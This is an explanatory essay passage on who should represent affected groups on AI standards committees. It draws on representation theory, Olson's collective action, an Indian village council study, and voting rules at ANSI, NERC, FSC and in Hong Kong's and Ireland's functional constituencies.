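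This is a version of what Mansbridge considers the greatest drawback of descriptive representation, the tendency to assume that all members of a group share some essential nature. Another drawback is weaker accountability, because people may trust a representative who resembles them and stop checking what she does. Pitkin went further and held that descriptive representation left no room for accountability. In *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015), Mansbridge adds that descriptive representation can draw attention to legislators' backgrounds and away from their ability and desire to promote good policies. The working teacher, for example, may know exactly what is wrong with the software but argue less effectively than a vendor's lawyer.

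### Representatives who appoint themselves

Nobody elected the founder of the campaign against automated marking, and she may never have taught. Montanaro's *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* discusses others in a similar position, including Oxfam, Amnesty International and the musician Bono. On most standard accounts, their lack of formal authorisation and accountability makes their claims undemocratic, however much good they do. Montanaro instead asks whether the people affected have some other way to accept the claim and hold the claimant to account. Members who can resign, or followers who can publicly disown a spokesman, have some of voters' power. Donors may have more, which is a problem when they are not the people affected.

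Nuske (2020) describes interest groups in general as non-elected, self-appointed representatives, and most organisations that might take a reserved seat fit that description. A teachers' union that elects its officials is accountable to its members, but it is self-appointed when it claims to speak for teachers who never joined. Sharing a background with the people represented may not be enough either. Montanaro suggests that members of a community may care less about shared background than about whether a representative communicates with them and gets results.

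A committee can also create a representative by accident. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that an audience makes someone an informal representative by treating her as one, for instance by inviting her to stand in for a group or by relying on her account of what the group wants. The group may have had no part in this, and she may not know it has happened. A teacher who agrees to describe her own classroom could later discover that the committee recorded her remarks as the position of the profession.

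The best choice for the place on the essay-marking committee depends on whether its holder will only advise or will also vote. The working teacher would probably be the most useful adviser, ideally alongside a colleague from a different kind of school. The elected official has a better claim to a vote, because a voting member helps to impose a rule on teachers who disagree with her. The campaign's founder could give evidence on the same terms as anyone else, but to be given a vote she would have to show that teachers can act if she misrepresents them.

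### Why some groups have no delegate to send

All this assumes that several people want the seat, but for some groups there may be nobody. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argues, against the common assumption, that large groups usually will not act together to advance a shared economic interest, even if every member would gain.

Suppose a committee is considering whether lenders' credit-scoring software must pass an outside test. The requirement would cost five vendors €2 million each, or €10 million in total. It would also reduce wrongful refusals, which would benefit 20 million loan applicants by an average of €5 each, or €100 million in total. Keeping an expert on the committee until the vote would cost €200,000, and an expert on either side would raise that side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

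For one vendor, the expert is worth 20% of €2 million, or €400,000. That is twice his cost of €200,000, so a vendor would send him even if it had to pay the full amount. Olson calls a group privileged when at least one member gains enough to act alone. If each vendor's stake were only €800,000, the expert would be worth €160,000 to each, and none would pay for him alone. But the five could split the cost at €40,000 each, and they would soon notice if one didn't pay.

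To the applicants as a group, sending an expert is worth 20% of €100 million, or €20 million, which is a hundred times his cost. If everyone contributed, each would pay one cent for an expected gain of €1. But one applicant's cent does not affect whether the expert goes, and if he does go, she benefits equally whether or not she paid. Even the time she would need to find out that the committee exists is worth more than €1. The same is true of every other applicant, so nobody pays. Olson calls a group latent when its members have a common interest but no individual reason to act on it, and he writes of "forgotten groups" who "suffer in silence".

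Some large groups do organise, and Olson explains the lobbying of many of them as a by-product of the services they offer members. A medical association can offer journals, training or insurance that only members receive, and then pay for lobbying out of their fees. Because members join for these benefits, the size of the association is poor evidence that they support its position on AI. Olson's argument concerns people who pursue their own economic interests, but some people join or donate because they care about others, which is how most children's charities survive. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) reports a more direct challenge from Gunnar Trumbull, who argues that weak, diffuse groups have a paradoxical political advantage. That could be true of groups whose cause politicians want to take up, but politicians seldom attend standards committees.

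Reserved seats therefore tend to go to groups that already have an organisation. If the credit-scoring committee reserves one seat for vendors and one for applicants, the vendors will fill theirs within a week. The applicants' seat may stay empty, or go to an organisation that was set up for some other purpose. Their delegate no longer has to compete for a place, but somebody still has to pay her for months of reading drafts. The EU partly addresses this by funding consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations to take part in standards work, and such funding may help a latent group more than the seat itself does.

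### Hard cases

A bank may refuse a woman a loan because of a score from software she has never seen. She probably does not know others in her position, and will have little reason to look for them once she has borrowed elsewhere or given up. A consumer organisation could take the seat, but it also speaks for borrowers who get cheaper loans when lenders turn more people away. A refused applicant could speak from experience, but serving would make her finances public. Salkin regards that sort of exposure as a good reason to let an outsider speak, so a debt adviser who sees such cases every week might be the best available delegate. The adviser would have no mandate from refused applicants, but lenders know who those applicants are, and a regulator could have lenders send them a short questionnaire. The adviser could then report their answers as well as her own impressions.

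Freelance translators with no association are easier to find than some other groups, but just as hard to organise. If a committee on machine translation gave "the translation sector" a seat, the seat would probably go to a trade body for agencies, which buy translators' work and may want to pay less for it. Electing a representative by occupation would require a list of translators. Without one, the committee could advertise for working translators and choose several, including some who correct machine output for a living and some who have lost work to it. They could advise from experience, but the committee should not describe their agreement as the consent of translators in general.

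Children cannot authorise someone to speak for them in the usual way, so charities usually do it. In practice, a charity often answers to its donors, who can withdraw their money. A charity that raises funds by warning of danger may find it hard to say that teenagers value talking to a chatbot in private. Parents also have a claim to speak for their children, but the dispute may be about privacy from parents. A committee could reasonably accept a charity as a trustee for small children. Where a rule affects older children, who can say what they want, the charity would have to ask them and report their answers, including those it thinks unwise.

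A profession's delegate can meet every formal test and still misrepresent its members' views. In an association of 1,000 radiologists, for example, the 600 senior members might want a standard that lets one of them approve scans that software has read, while the 400 junior members object because they learn the work by reading those scans. If the association elects one delegate by majority vote, the seniors choose the delegate, and the committee hears that radiologists support the rule. If it elects two by a proportional method, any group with more than a third of the votes can secure one, so the juniors can too. Where there is only one seat, the association could require its delegate to report how its members divided. This would take almost no effort, but it would weaken the delegate's position in negotiation, which is presumably why organisations are reluctant to do it.

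Consultants raise a different difficulty because, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, they do not have to declare publicly whose interest they are paid to represent. The organisation found 143 people who said online that they worked on the European AI standards committee, and 24 of them came from consultancies. That proportion may be wrong, because the organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying and its sample leaves out anyone who did not mention the work online, but the lack of a duty to declare matters more and does not depend on the count. A consultant may have a client who authorised him, instructs him and can dismiss him, and may represent that client well. But if the other members do not know who the client is, they cannot tell an independent opinion from a paid one, and they may count the same interest twice. One participant told the organisation of seeing people from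 seven countries voice very similar opinions, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager." A committee that wants to keep a seat for users of AI would have to ask who pays a candidate before it could tell whether he belongs in that seat.

### Evidence from village councils in India

It is hard to test whether it matters who holds a position, because groups that win seats often already have more public support. In India, a constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council headships for women, and officials chose the councils by taking every third one from a list ordered by an old serial number. Because this selection did not depend on local support for women, *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) could attribute differences between reserved and unreserved councils to the reservation. The study covered 161 councils in Birbhum, West Bengal, 54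 of which had reserved headships, and 100 hamlets in Udaipur, Rajasthan, 40 of which were under councils with reserved headships.

To find out what women and men wanted, they recorded the requests each had brought to the council in the previous six months. They also looked at what the councils had built or repaired over about two years. The table shows what share of all public works requests were for water and for roads, followed by the average result in each kind of council.

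| District and service | Women's requests | Men's requests | Headship reserved for a woman | Headship not reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birbhum, drinking water | 31% | 17% | 23.8 facilities built or repaired per village | 14.7 |
| Birbhum, roads | 31% | 25% | 41% of villages had good roads | 23% |
| Udaipur, drinking water | 54% | 43% | 7.3 facilities built or repaired per hamlet | 4.7 |
| Udaipur, roads | 13% | 23% | 90% of hamlets had good roads | 98% |

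The results for roads are the most persuasive. Women asked for them more often than men in Birbhum and less often in Udaipur, and reservation improved roads in Birbhum but worsened them in Udaipur. If women heads had simply been more energetic, roads should have been better in both places. Irrigation in Birbhum did not fit the pattern, because men asked for it far more often than women, yet reservation made no significant difference to it.

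Women heads were also poorer, less educated and less experienced than men, and less likely to win another term. To check whether these differences explained the results, Chattopadhyay and Duflo compared the women with men who were also new to the headship, with men whose own headships were about to become reserved, and with men from similarly disadvantaged castes and tribes. The estimates hardly changed in these comparisons.

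The women heads seem to have served women better because they wanted the same things, not because they listened more closely. Once the researchers allowed for what women in the district generally wanted, they found no sign that a woman head responded more to the complaints of women in a particular village. This supports Mansbridge's argument for shared experience, but it is not quite responsiveness, since a change in one village's wishes would not necessarily have changed what its head did.

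The study also gives reasons for caution about what seats alone can achieve. West Bengal first reserved ordinary council seats for women. Their share of those seats rose to 36%, but women headed only 196 of the 3,324 councils. People considered this reform a disappointment because only the head of a council had effective power. When headships were later reserved, husbands helped 43% of the women who held them, while wives helped 13% of the heads elsewhere, so some of the women may have had less control than their title implied. In Udaipur, none of the women who had won a reserved headship kept it after the reservation moved to another council. The findings come from two districts in the first years of the policy, and they measure what councils built, not whether women's lives improved.

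A delegate on a standards committee is one voice among many, which puts her in a much weaker position than the head of a village council, who was the only full-time member of a body that spent public money. Villagers also elected their councillors from among their neighbours, whereas an organisation usually picks its delegate, often from its staff. This difference matters because the Indian effect came from the women's own preferences. A professional lobbyist for loan applicants may never have had trouble borrowing, and on a new question she will probably follow her organisation's policy rather than her own experience. The nearest equivalent to the Indian reform on the essay-marking committee would be to reserve the chair for a working teacher whom other teachers had helped elect.

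## How seats and votes are weighted

A committee with a representative for each interest must still decide how much influence each interest has. It can limit the number of members from any one interest, or admit anyone who wants to join and adjust the weight of their votes. Either method can change the result of a vote even if members' opinions stay the same.

In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample of the European AI standards committee, 54 people worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society. The sample is incomplete and open to dispute, and this example leaves out the other 29 people in it. The committee does not vote by headcount or by interest category, but its make-up is useful for comparing the rules that other bodies use. Suppose the 36 people from universities, think tanks and civil society back a clause that requires outside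 tests of hiring software, and the other 78 oppose it. In a headcount vote, the clause would get 31.6% support.

### Caps on membership

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards in the United States and approves their texts as American National Standards. ANSI (2025) bars any interest category from dominating the work. For safety-related standards, its criterion for balance is that "no single interest category constitutes more than one-third of the membership". For other standards, no category may form a majority.

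These limits are flexible. ANSI calls them the historical criteria and says that a process "should", not "shall", have a balance of interests. A committee that exceeds a limit has to seek members from other categories but need not find any. A standards developer can also ask ANSI to approve a different formula. The ban on dominance is stricter, but ANSI requires a test for it only if someone with an interest in the standard complains in writing. In February, ANSI (2026) asked developers to confirm that they complied with this edition. The information technology laboratory of NIST, the US standards agency, treats ANSI's requirements as the final authority for its own American National Standards, according to NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025).

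The one-third cap makes most sense alongside a two-thirds threshold for approval. ANSI lets each developer define consensus, but its example requires a majority of members to cast a vote, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those who vote yes or no to approve. On a committee of 21 with seven producers, the other fourteen have exactly the two-thirds needed to pass a standard that every producer opposes. If one of the fourteen abstains, the vote is 13 to 7, or 65%, and the standard fails. The cap therefore denies a single category a veto only if every other member votes yes. ANSI does give outvoted members some recourse, because the developer must answer each objection in writing and report unresolved ones to the members, who may then change their votes.

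By ANSI's criteria, the European sample is badly out of balance for a safety-related standard. Company staff make up 47% of the 114, or 68% with consultants included. For other standards, the balance depends on how the consultants are classified, because company staff are a majority only if consultants are counted with them. ANSI typically classifies consultants by the interests of the employer or sponsor they represent. It also requires members to disclose certain funding, and lets interested parties ask for each member's name, affiliation and category. The European committee's confidentiality rules would make it difficult to check the classifications this way.

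The number of categories also matters. ANSI tells developers to consider at least producers, users and a general-interest category. If a committee has exactly three categories and none may exceed a third of the members, all three must be the same size. Divided into business, academia and civil society, the European sample could meet the cap only by removing 75 people to leave 13 in each category, or by recruiting many more outsiders. A developer in that position has a practical reason to define more categories.

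ANSI prohibits categories whose purpose is to avoid the balance requirement, but it can be hard to tell whether a category was created for that reason. One ANSI notice, on the handling of emergency calls, lists only three categories. Another, for a standard on healthy indoor environments, lists ten, with producers and trade associations separate. If a trade association's members are producers, the same industry could fill both categories and stay within the limit in each.

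The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American body that writes fire and electrical codes, sorts the members of its technical committees into nine categories: manufacturers, users, installers and maintainers, labour, research and testing laboratories, enforcing authorities, insurers, consumers, and special experts, who have relevant expertise but represent none of the other eight. No category may hold more than a third of a committee's votes. Manufacturers therefore cannot fill a committee alone, but three categories together could. On a committee for hiring software, a vendor, a firm that installs the vendor's product and a consultant sitting as a special expert might all want the same weak test.

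### Weighting votes by segment

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory rules for the power grid. Any number of its members can join a vote. NERC sorts them into ten segments and gives each segment with enough voters the same weight. AI companies now have a direct interest in these votes. Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, reports that proposed standards for large computing sites, including AI facilities, passed under this system in October 2026. NERC submitted its proposal to the federal energy regulator in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). The standards cover grid reliability, not how AI models behave.

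NERC (2025) sets out the voting rule in a white paper on reform. At least 75% of the members who signed up for a ballot must respond. Yes votes count, and so do no votes that come with comments. Abstentions and unexplained no votes do not affect the level of support. For each segment i, let y be the number of yes votes and n the number of no votes with comments. Then:

- the segment's level of support is pᵢ = yᵢ / (yᵢ + nᵢ);
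- its weight is wᵢ = 1 if at least ten such votes come in, and (yᵢ + nᵢ) / 10 if fewer do;
- overall support is (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀), leaving out any segment with no such votes.

The standard passes if overall support is at least two-thirds.

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) works through two hypothetical ballots. In one, 346 members vote yes and 116 vote no, which is 74.9% support by headcount. Transmission owners, who run the high-voltage lines, favour the standard by 200 to 40, but electricity generators oppose it by 10 to 7. Each of these segments has a weight of 1, so a generator's vote counts about fourteen times as much as a transmission owner's. Weighted support is 68.6%, and the standard narrowly passes. It would fail if three generators, or 38 transmission owners, switched from yes to no.

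The reduced weight for small segments prevents even odder results. The only large electricity customer in that ballot abstained. If it had voted no with a comment, its segment would have had a weight of 0.1, and the standard would still have passed with 67.8%. At full weight, the same vote would have lowered support to 61.0% and defeated the standard, in a ballot with 346 other voters.

In NERC's other example, support reaches 83.1% but the standard fails because only 177 of the 275 pool members respond. If the 75 transmission owners who did not respond had all voted no with comments, the ballot would have had enough responses and the standard would have passed with 74.0% support. Under this rule, an organised group of opponents can sometimes block a standard by not voting, even when their no votes would not have blocked it.

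NERC's white paper describes problems in an existing voting system. A company and its affiliates get one vote in every segment for which they qualify, so a utility that owns power lines, generates electricity and sells it to households can vote several times. Some respondents to NERC's survey complained that such companies can dominate a ballot. Four of the ten segments have never reached full weight, and the segments for electricity users, whom Olson would expect to stay away, are chronically short of members. Giving full segments equal weight does little to help those that never fill. Many respondents wanted votes weighted by impact, which resembles Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to weight them by stake and raises the same problem of who measures it.

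NERC is reforming the process. Its board accepted a task force's recommendations in February 2026 (Mitchell 2026, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*). The new design keeps the two-thirds threshold for weighted support but replaces repeated ballots with a single ballot to confirm agreement (Shockley, *Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing*). NERC scheduled a vote on the revised rules for 16 to 26 October 2026, according to Texas RE. Some utilities worry that the changes favour speed over quality. Curry raises another concern in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?*, that merging segments will reduce individual participation.

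### Three chambers with a veto each

If nine full NERC segments support a standard unanimously, the tenth cannot block it. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), an international body that sets rules for certifying well-managed forests, gives its groups more protection. Members join an environmental, social or economic chamber. FSC gives each chamber 33.3% of the total vote, however many members it has, and splits that share equally between members from the richer "North" and the poorer "South".

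The quorum for FSC's general assembly in October 2025 was more than half of the voting power in each chamber (FSC, 2025). To pass, a motion needed a simple majority in every chamber and two-thirds of the voting power overall. Abstentions counted towards the quorum but not towards the result. FSC defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, and treats a motion that meets these thresholds as having achieved it.

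A motion with 51% support in every chamber fails because 51% is too little overall. A motion with unanimous support in two chambers and 49% in the third has 83% overall, but fails because it lacks a majority in the third. The division between North and South makes blocking even easier. If everyone votes, the southern members of one chamber hold half its weight, so they can block a motion by voting together against it, even though they have only a sixth of the total voting power.

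FSC does not apply its weights when setting the agenda. Before the assembly, members ranked the policy motions in a survey that counted every member equally, and motions the assembly did not reach lapsed. The chamber with the most members could therefore push its own motions to the front, although it could not pass them alone. Amendments during the week needed support from at least ten members of each chamber, which protected the other chambers against late changes to the text.

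### The European example in three chambers

If the 114 people in the European sample voted in three equally weighted chambers, with the consultants in the business chamber, the clause on outside tests would have no support in that chamber and unanimous support in the other two. Its average support would be 66.7%, which is more than twice its support by headcount and just reaches a two-thirds threshold.

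The consultants might object that they are independent experts and belong with the academics. If the committee agreed, the academic chamber would have 47 members, 23 of whom support the clause. Support in that chamber would fall to 48.9%, and overall support to 49.6%. The clause would then fail even under a simple-majority rule.

| Rule | Business support | Academic support | Civil-society support | Result |
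|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0 of 78 | 23 of 23 | 13 of 13 | 31.6% |
| Three equal chambers | 0 of 78 | 23 of 23 | 13 of 13 | 66.7% |
| Three equal chambers, consultants with academics | 0 of 54 | 23 of 47 | 13 of 13 | 49.6% |

Opponents of the clause would have a better chance of defeating it by disputing how 24 people are classified than by arguing about hiring software. A rule like ANSI's, which classifies consultants by who pays them, would move most of those with vendor clients back to the business chamber. But some consultants may be independent, and putting them all with business would misrepresent them.

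The number of chambers is just as open to argument. Vendors of hiring software and employers who buy it have different interests, so they could reasonably ask for separate chambers. With four chambers and the same opinions, support would be 50%. With three, each civil-society member has six times the voting weight of each business member, and a critic could object that nobody elected the 13 civil-society members. Giving the chambers equal weight reflects a value judgement that the three interests deserve equal power. Other institutions have made different choices. The International Labour Organization gives governments half the votes and employers and workers a quarter each, while Hong Kong's legislature counts some votes separately in two groups of members.

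Turnout also affects the result. Under NERC's formula, if only nine of the 13 civil-society members voted, their chamber's weight would drop to 0.9 and overall support to 65.5%, just below two-thirds. A charity that could not spare its delegate might therefore cause a proposal it supports to fail.

If every chamber had to agree, as at FSC, business and civil society would each have a veto. Business would block the clause whichever chamber the consultants sat in, and civil society could block a standard it thought too weak. Whether civil society's veto helps depends on what happens without a standard. A vendor that would face strict legal duties anyway needs the standard as a cheap way to comply, so it has reason to compromise. If the legislature responds to a missing standard by postponing the duties, as it did with the AI Act, a veto helps the vendor more than it helps civil society.

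### How the European committee decides

The European committee's experts write drafts in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. National standards bodies then vote on the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory explains that each body has a "mirror committee" of its own members, who agree on a national position. The head of the delegation must convey that position even if she or her employer disagrees with it. The consumer, union and other groups that the EU funds can join the discussion but cannot vote.

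Grouping people by country can exaggerate a majority. Suppose every mirror committee had the same mix as the sample. Supporters of the testing clause would be outnumbered about two to one in each country, and if each national body followed its majority, the clause would get no votes. Because the mirror committees seek consensus, a determined minority might persuade some of them to abstain or accept a weaker clause. A group that is small everywhere still does worse under this system than one with a majority in a few countries. A company with offices in several countries can also join several mirror committees, much as a large utility can vote in several NERC segments.

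### How steel producers packed a vote

Weights and categories offer little protection if a group can bring in new voters just before a decision. Many American state and local governments adopt the NFPA's National Electrical Code as law. The code once approved steel but not plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, proposed approving both, and one of the NFPA's professional panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting.

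Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, then agreed with other steel interests and independent sales agents to pack the meeting with new members "whose only function was to vote against" the proposal, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). They brought 230, according to Quimbee's summary of the case, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, and with everyone else voting the same way, it would have won by 390 to 164. The association had more than 31,500 members, according to Casebriefs' page on the case, so fewer than 3% of them voted.

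Indian Head sued under antitrust law. The jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples, according to Judge Lumbard of the appeals court. The trial judge set the verdict aside because American law protects people who lobby the government from antitrust claims, even when they lobby for a restraint on trade. The appeals court disagreed, and in 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the appeals court by seven votes to two.

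The majority held that a private association whose members have business reasons to restrain competition does not become a legislature merely because governments routinely adopt its code. Allied Tube's compliance with the letter of the association's rules did not excuse its conduct. The majority reasoned that private standards can benefit competition only if safeguards stop members with an economic interest from biasing the process, and that an association cannot make anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules without those safeguards.

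The ruling applies to economically interested parties that help to make the decision, and to harm that the standard causes through its own effect on the market. It therefore mainly helps competitors. If AI vendors packed an American committee to keep a rival's testing method out of a standard, the rival might have a claim. Job applicants would find it harder to bring one if vendors packed the committee to weaken a bias test they all disliked, because the weaker test might not exclude any competitor.

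The panel had approved the plastic conduit, and the steel interests won at the open meeting afterwards, so a cap on the panel's membership would not have changed the result. Counting votes by category might have changed it, because 230 extra voters in a manufacturers' chamber would not have increased that chamber's weight. The recruits could have tried to register as users or installers instead, so the association would have had to check who had sent them.

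NERC members sign up to vote on a project during the first 30 days of the initial comment period, and once the initial ballot ends, nobody can normally join the voter list until the project is over. This makes it harder to flood a later ballot, although NERC's task force criticises the short sign-up period for keeping legitimate participants out. Under the planned reform, a member could vote after taking part in at least one comment period. That would admit latecomers who have followed the work, but a company that can recruit 230 people for a meeting could probably get them to comment too.

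## Functional constituencies: members elected by occupation or sector

A functional constituency lets an occupation or sector elect its own members. Without such elections, a committee can divide its votes among interests and still be full of people whom nobody in those interests chose. Hong Kong, Ireland and Slovenia have used some version of this system in their legislatures. Brazil has used it in its Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, after its Portuguese initials), which is the closest of the four bodies to a committee on AI standards.

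| Body | Members who sit for an occupation or sector | Who elects them | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong's Legislative Council | 30 of 90 | Members of some professions; companies and associations in other sectors | Passing laws, within tight limits on members' own proposals |
| Ireland's Seanad (senate) | 43 of 60 | National and local politicians | Delaying a bill |
| Slovenia's National Council | 18 of 40 | Delegates from each sector's organisations | Making the lower house vote again |
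| Brazil's CGI.br | 11 of 21 | Registered organisations in each sector | Overseeing the .br domain and recommending internet policy |

### Who votes in Hong Kong

Until 1985 the colonial government appointed every member of Hong Kong's Legislative Council, often from business and the professions. Loh (2006), in *Functional Constituencies*, describes the functional seats as first a way for the same elites to win elections, and later a counterweight to the members whom the public elected by district. Loh had sat in the council and ran a think tank that wanted to reform the system, so the book is a critic's account, though a well-documented one.

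At the 2004 election, 199,539 voters were registered for 30 functional seats and 3.2 million for 30 district seats. On average, a functional voter had about 16 times as much power over a functional seat as an ordinary voter had over a district seat. Individual functional voters could also vote in their district.

Many voters in functional constituencies are companies or associations. Under this system, called corporate voting, each appoints a person to cast its vote. Loh points out that even candidates can hardly find out how a company decides, or whether its representative follows the decision. Somebody who controls several companies may also control several votes. According to the campaign group Hong Kong Human Rights Monitor, one developer's chairman and his companies held 3–4% of the votes in the real estate constituency in 1998. A judge later dismissed a constitutional challenge to corporate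 voting, but stressed that he had not ruled on whether the system was wise.

In 2021 Beijing enlarged the council from 70 members to 90, but cut district seats from 35 to 20 and functional seats from 35 to 30. An Election Committee of about 1,500 people, which also chooses the city's leader, fills the other 40. Five of the functional seats Beijing abolished had been unusual because every resident without another functional vote could vote for them. They drew 1.6 million votes in 2012.

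Corporate voting also spread. The Electoral Affairs Commission's *Report on the 2025 Legislative Council General Election* (2026) lists 28 functional constituencies, 19 of which have only corporate electors. The 8,397 organisations in those 19 make up 4% of the functional register but elect 21 of the 30 members, and 185,277 individual voters elect the other nine. Education has 74,987 voters, while finance has 112, insurance 120 and catering 136. Technology and Innovation has the smallest electorate, with 71 organisations, and replaced an information technology constituency that had about 12,000 registered voters.

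Seats with small electorates often went uncontested. Loh counts 11 functional seats with a single candidate in 2004, and a study of the 2012 election lists 15, including all three labour seats. One of the commercial constituencies was uncontested at every election from 1985 to 2016. In December 2025, by contrast, all 30 functional seats were contested, with 60 candidates in total. But a review committee decides who may stand, after the national security police have checked each candidate, and most opposition politicians were by then in prison, in exile or barred from running. The committee approved everyone who applied. Turnout was 40.09% in the functional constituencies and 31.9% in the districts, according to the government's notice *1.3m vote in LegCo election* (2025). The Standard reported that the winner in wholesale and retail received 827 votes and his opponent 149.

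### How functional members used their votes

Before 2021, a government bill needed only a simple majority of the members present. A member's own bill, motion or amendment needed a majority among the functional members and another among the district members. In Loh's example, a proposal backed by all 30 district members and 14 of the 30 functional members would fail with 44 votes out of 60. Abstaining had the same effect as voting no. Members also needed the chief executive's written consent for any bill related to government policy, and could not introduce bills on public spending. In practice they could amend government bills or propose motions, most of which only expressed an opinion.

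*Legislative Rules in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes* (Smyth, Bianco and Chan, 2019) analyses 629 recorded votes from two periods between 2008 and 2014. It uses them to estimate each member's position on two scales, one for democracy and Beijing's control, the other for markets and welfare. It then calculates which policies could survive open debate and amendment among district members and among functional members. For the council elected in 2012, the two sets of policies did not overlap, so a majority of functional members would reject any change that a majority of district members would accept.

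Their statistical model of the votes supports the same conclusion. A motion from a member with the average views of the DAB, the largest pro-government party, had about an even chance of passing (log-odds of 0.03). The log-odds were 3.9 higher for a government proposal, which implies a 98% chance. They were 2.6 lower for a member's amendment to a government proposal, which implies about a 7% chance for a DAB member and less for an opponent of the government. Only one government measure in the whole data set failed.

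This does not show that the separate count was decisive. Pro-government members held most of the functional seats and nearly half of the district seats, so they had an overall majority and could have defeated most opposition amendments without a separate count. A better measure is the number of proposals that failed only because of the separate count. The group Catholic Monitors found a record 98 such motions in one session, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Split voting' and abstentions kill record number of Legco proposals*. Few would have changed a law, but some mattered. Charles Mok, who sat for information technology, proposed using the council's powers to investigate a government decision on television licences. District members supported the motion, but functional members voted it down.

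The opposition also lost a larger share of its motions than other members did. The South China Morning Post reported that in one session more than a third of opposition motions failed, compared with one in six from pro-government and functional members. The rule explains only part of this gap, since Smyth and colleagues found that the government's supporters tended to propose uncontroversial motions, such as one praising Confucian medicine.

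Functional members' daily work shows more clearly what they wanted. In Loh's collection, Rowena Kwok and Chow Chiu Tak examined members' questions, amendments, attendance and votes on social policy between 1998 and 2004. Functional members were most conscientious when their own sector had something at stake. On other matters they tended to follow their party or support the government. Tony Latter found a similar pattern in economic policy, where only a third of functional members took independent positions to any significant degree.

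The engineers' member, Raymond Ho, told his voters in a letter before the 2004 election that his efforts had led the government to commit $29 billion a year to infrastructure, about 10% more than before. Engineers would probably call that good representation. It would count as capture only if the city did not need the works, and the letter does not show whether it did. Competition law is a more troubling case. Functional members opposed a general law against practices such as price-fixing, and Loh describes Hong Kong in 2006 as the only developed economy without one. Some of the sectors in the council had an obvious interest in preventing a law that would clearly benefit the public. The council did pass one in 2012, but on the initiative of the government, whose proposals business members could obstruct far less easily than a colleague's.

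Some sectors got little from their seats because their members rarely voted. In 2008, 14 functional members won their seats unopposed. Four of the six members who voted least in a later session came from that group, according to the South China Morning Post's *Easy come*. If six members were drawn at random from the 60-member council, four or more would come from the group only about 2% of the time. Winning unopposed may not have caused the missed votes, since a prominent businessman may both deter challengers and have little time for the council.

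### Separating the seats from the system around them

Election by occupation does not by itself produce a council that favours business and the government. For the 1995 election Chris Patten, the last British governor, created nine functional constituencies that gave a vote to most working adults, and the functional electorate rose to more than 1.1 million. The 171,534 voters in one of the nine, which covered finance, insurance, property and business services, elected a member of the Democratic Party. After the handover to China in 1997, the new government replaced that constituency with one for insurance, in which fewer than 200 companies held the votes instead of the industry's staff. The whole functional electorate fell below 140,000.

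Much else changed in 1997, so this is not a clean experiment. But a similar contrast appeared within later councils. Lawyers, who vote as individuals, chose pro-democracy members from 1995 until the last of them was disqualified in 2020, while corporate electors mostly chose the government's allies. Lawyers may be more liberal than companies whatever the voting system. Even so, the record suggests that giving votes to firms affected who won more than dividing voters by occupation did.

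The power to block motions came instead from a voting rule in Hong Kong's constitution, which had this effect only because the two groups of members disagreed. When Smyth and colleagues simulated a council in which the DAB gained two district seats from the opposition, some amendments could have won majorities in both groups. The limits on members' bills and a chief executive the public did not elect would have weakened the council even if every seat had been a district seat.

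Since 2021 it has been almost impossible to tell what the functional seats contribute, because candidates for all three kinds of seat have to pass the same vetting. This has removed most of the disagreement that the older studies measured. Andrew Leung, the council's president, conceded that the legislative process had become "boring", according to the South China Morning Post. The separate count now divides Election Committee members from everyone else. Functional members hold 30 of the 50 seats in the second group, so they could still block a colleague's bill if they voted together.

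At the 2021 election, held under the new arrangement, turnout reached 98.96% in a new constituency for mainland Chinese enterprises but only 18.27% in social welfare, where voters had traditionally supported the opposition, according to The Standard's *Highs and lows mark functional constituencies races*. Social workers still had their own seat, but most evidently saw little reason to vote when the candidates they had once supported could not stand. Many district voters also stayed away. The low turnout is therefore stronger evidence against the vetting than against occupational seats.

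### Ireland: occupational panels that politicians elect

Ireland's constitution of 1937 divides 43 of the Seanad's 60 seats among five vocational panels: agriculture, labour, industry and commerce, culture and education, and public administration. Candidates must have "knowledge and practical experience" of their panel's field. Professional bodies, unions and other organisations can nominate them, but so can any four members of parliament. The prime minister appoints another 11 senators, and university graduates elect the remaining six.

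Members of the newly elected lower house, outgoing senators and the country's councillors, fewer than 1,200 people in total, vote for all five panels. Being a farmer or a worker does not give someone a vote for the agricultural or labour panel. Councillors make up about four-fifths of the electorate, so candidates spend the campaign visiting them, and a party that did well in the last local elections starts with a large block of votes.

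Parties win most of the seats. After the January 2025 election, they held 20 of the 23 seats on the labour, administrative, and cultural and educational panels. The Labour Party had one of the 11 senators on the labour panel, while Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, the two large centre and centre-right parties, had three each. A trade unionist can still win a seat on that panel, but needs politicians' votes.

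The sectors on the Seanad's panels have almost no hold over its members. This protects it from capture by those sectors, but it also leaves a nurse who disliked a senator's vote on hospitals with no way to punish him. University graduates, by contrast, elect their own senators. In 1971 three of these senators, including the future president Mary Robinson, introduced a bill to legalise contraception, an issue the large parties would not take up. The Seanad refused even to give the bill a first reading. The episode suggests that senators with their own electorate are freer to raise unpopular questions, though graduates in Ireland at that time were a small and privileged group.

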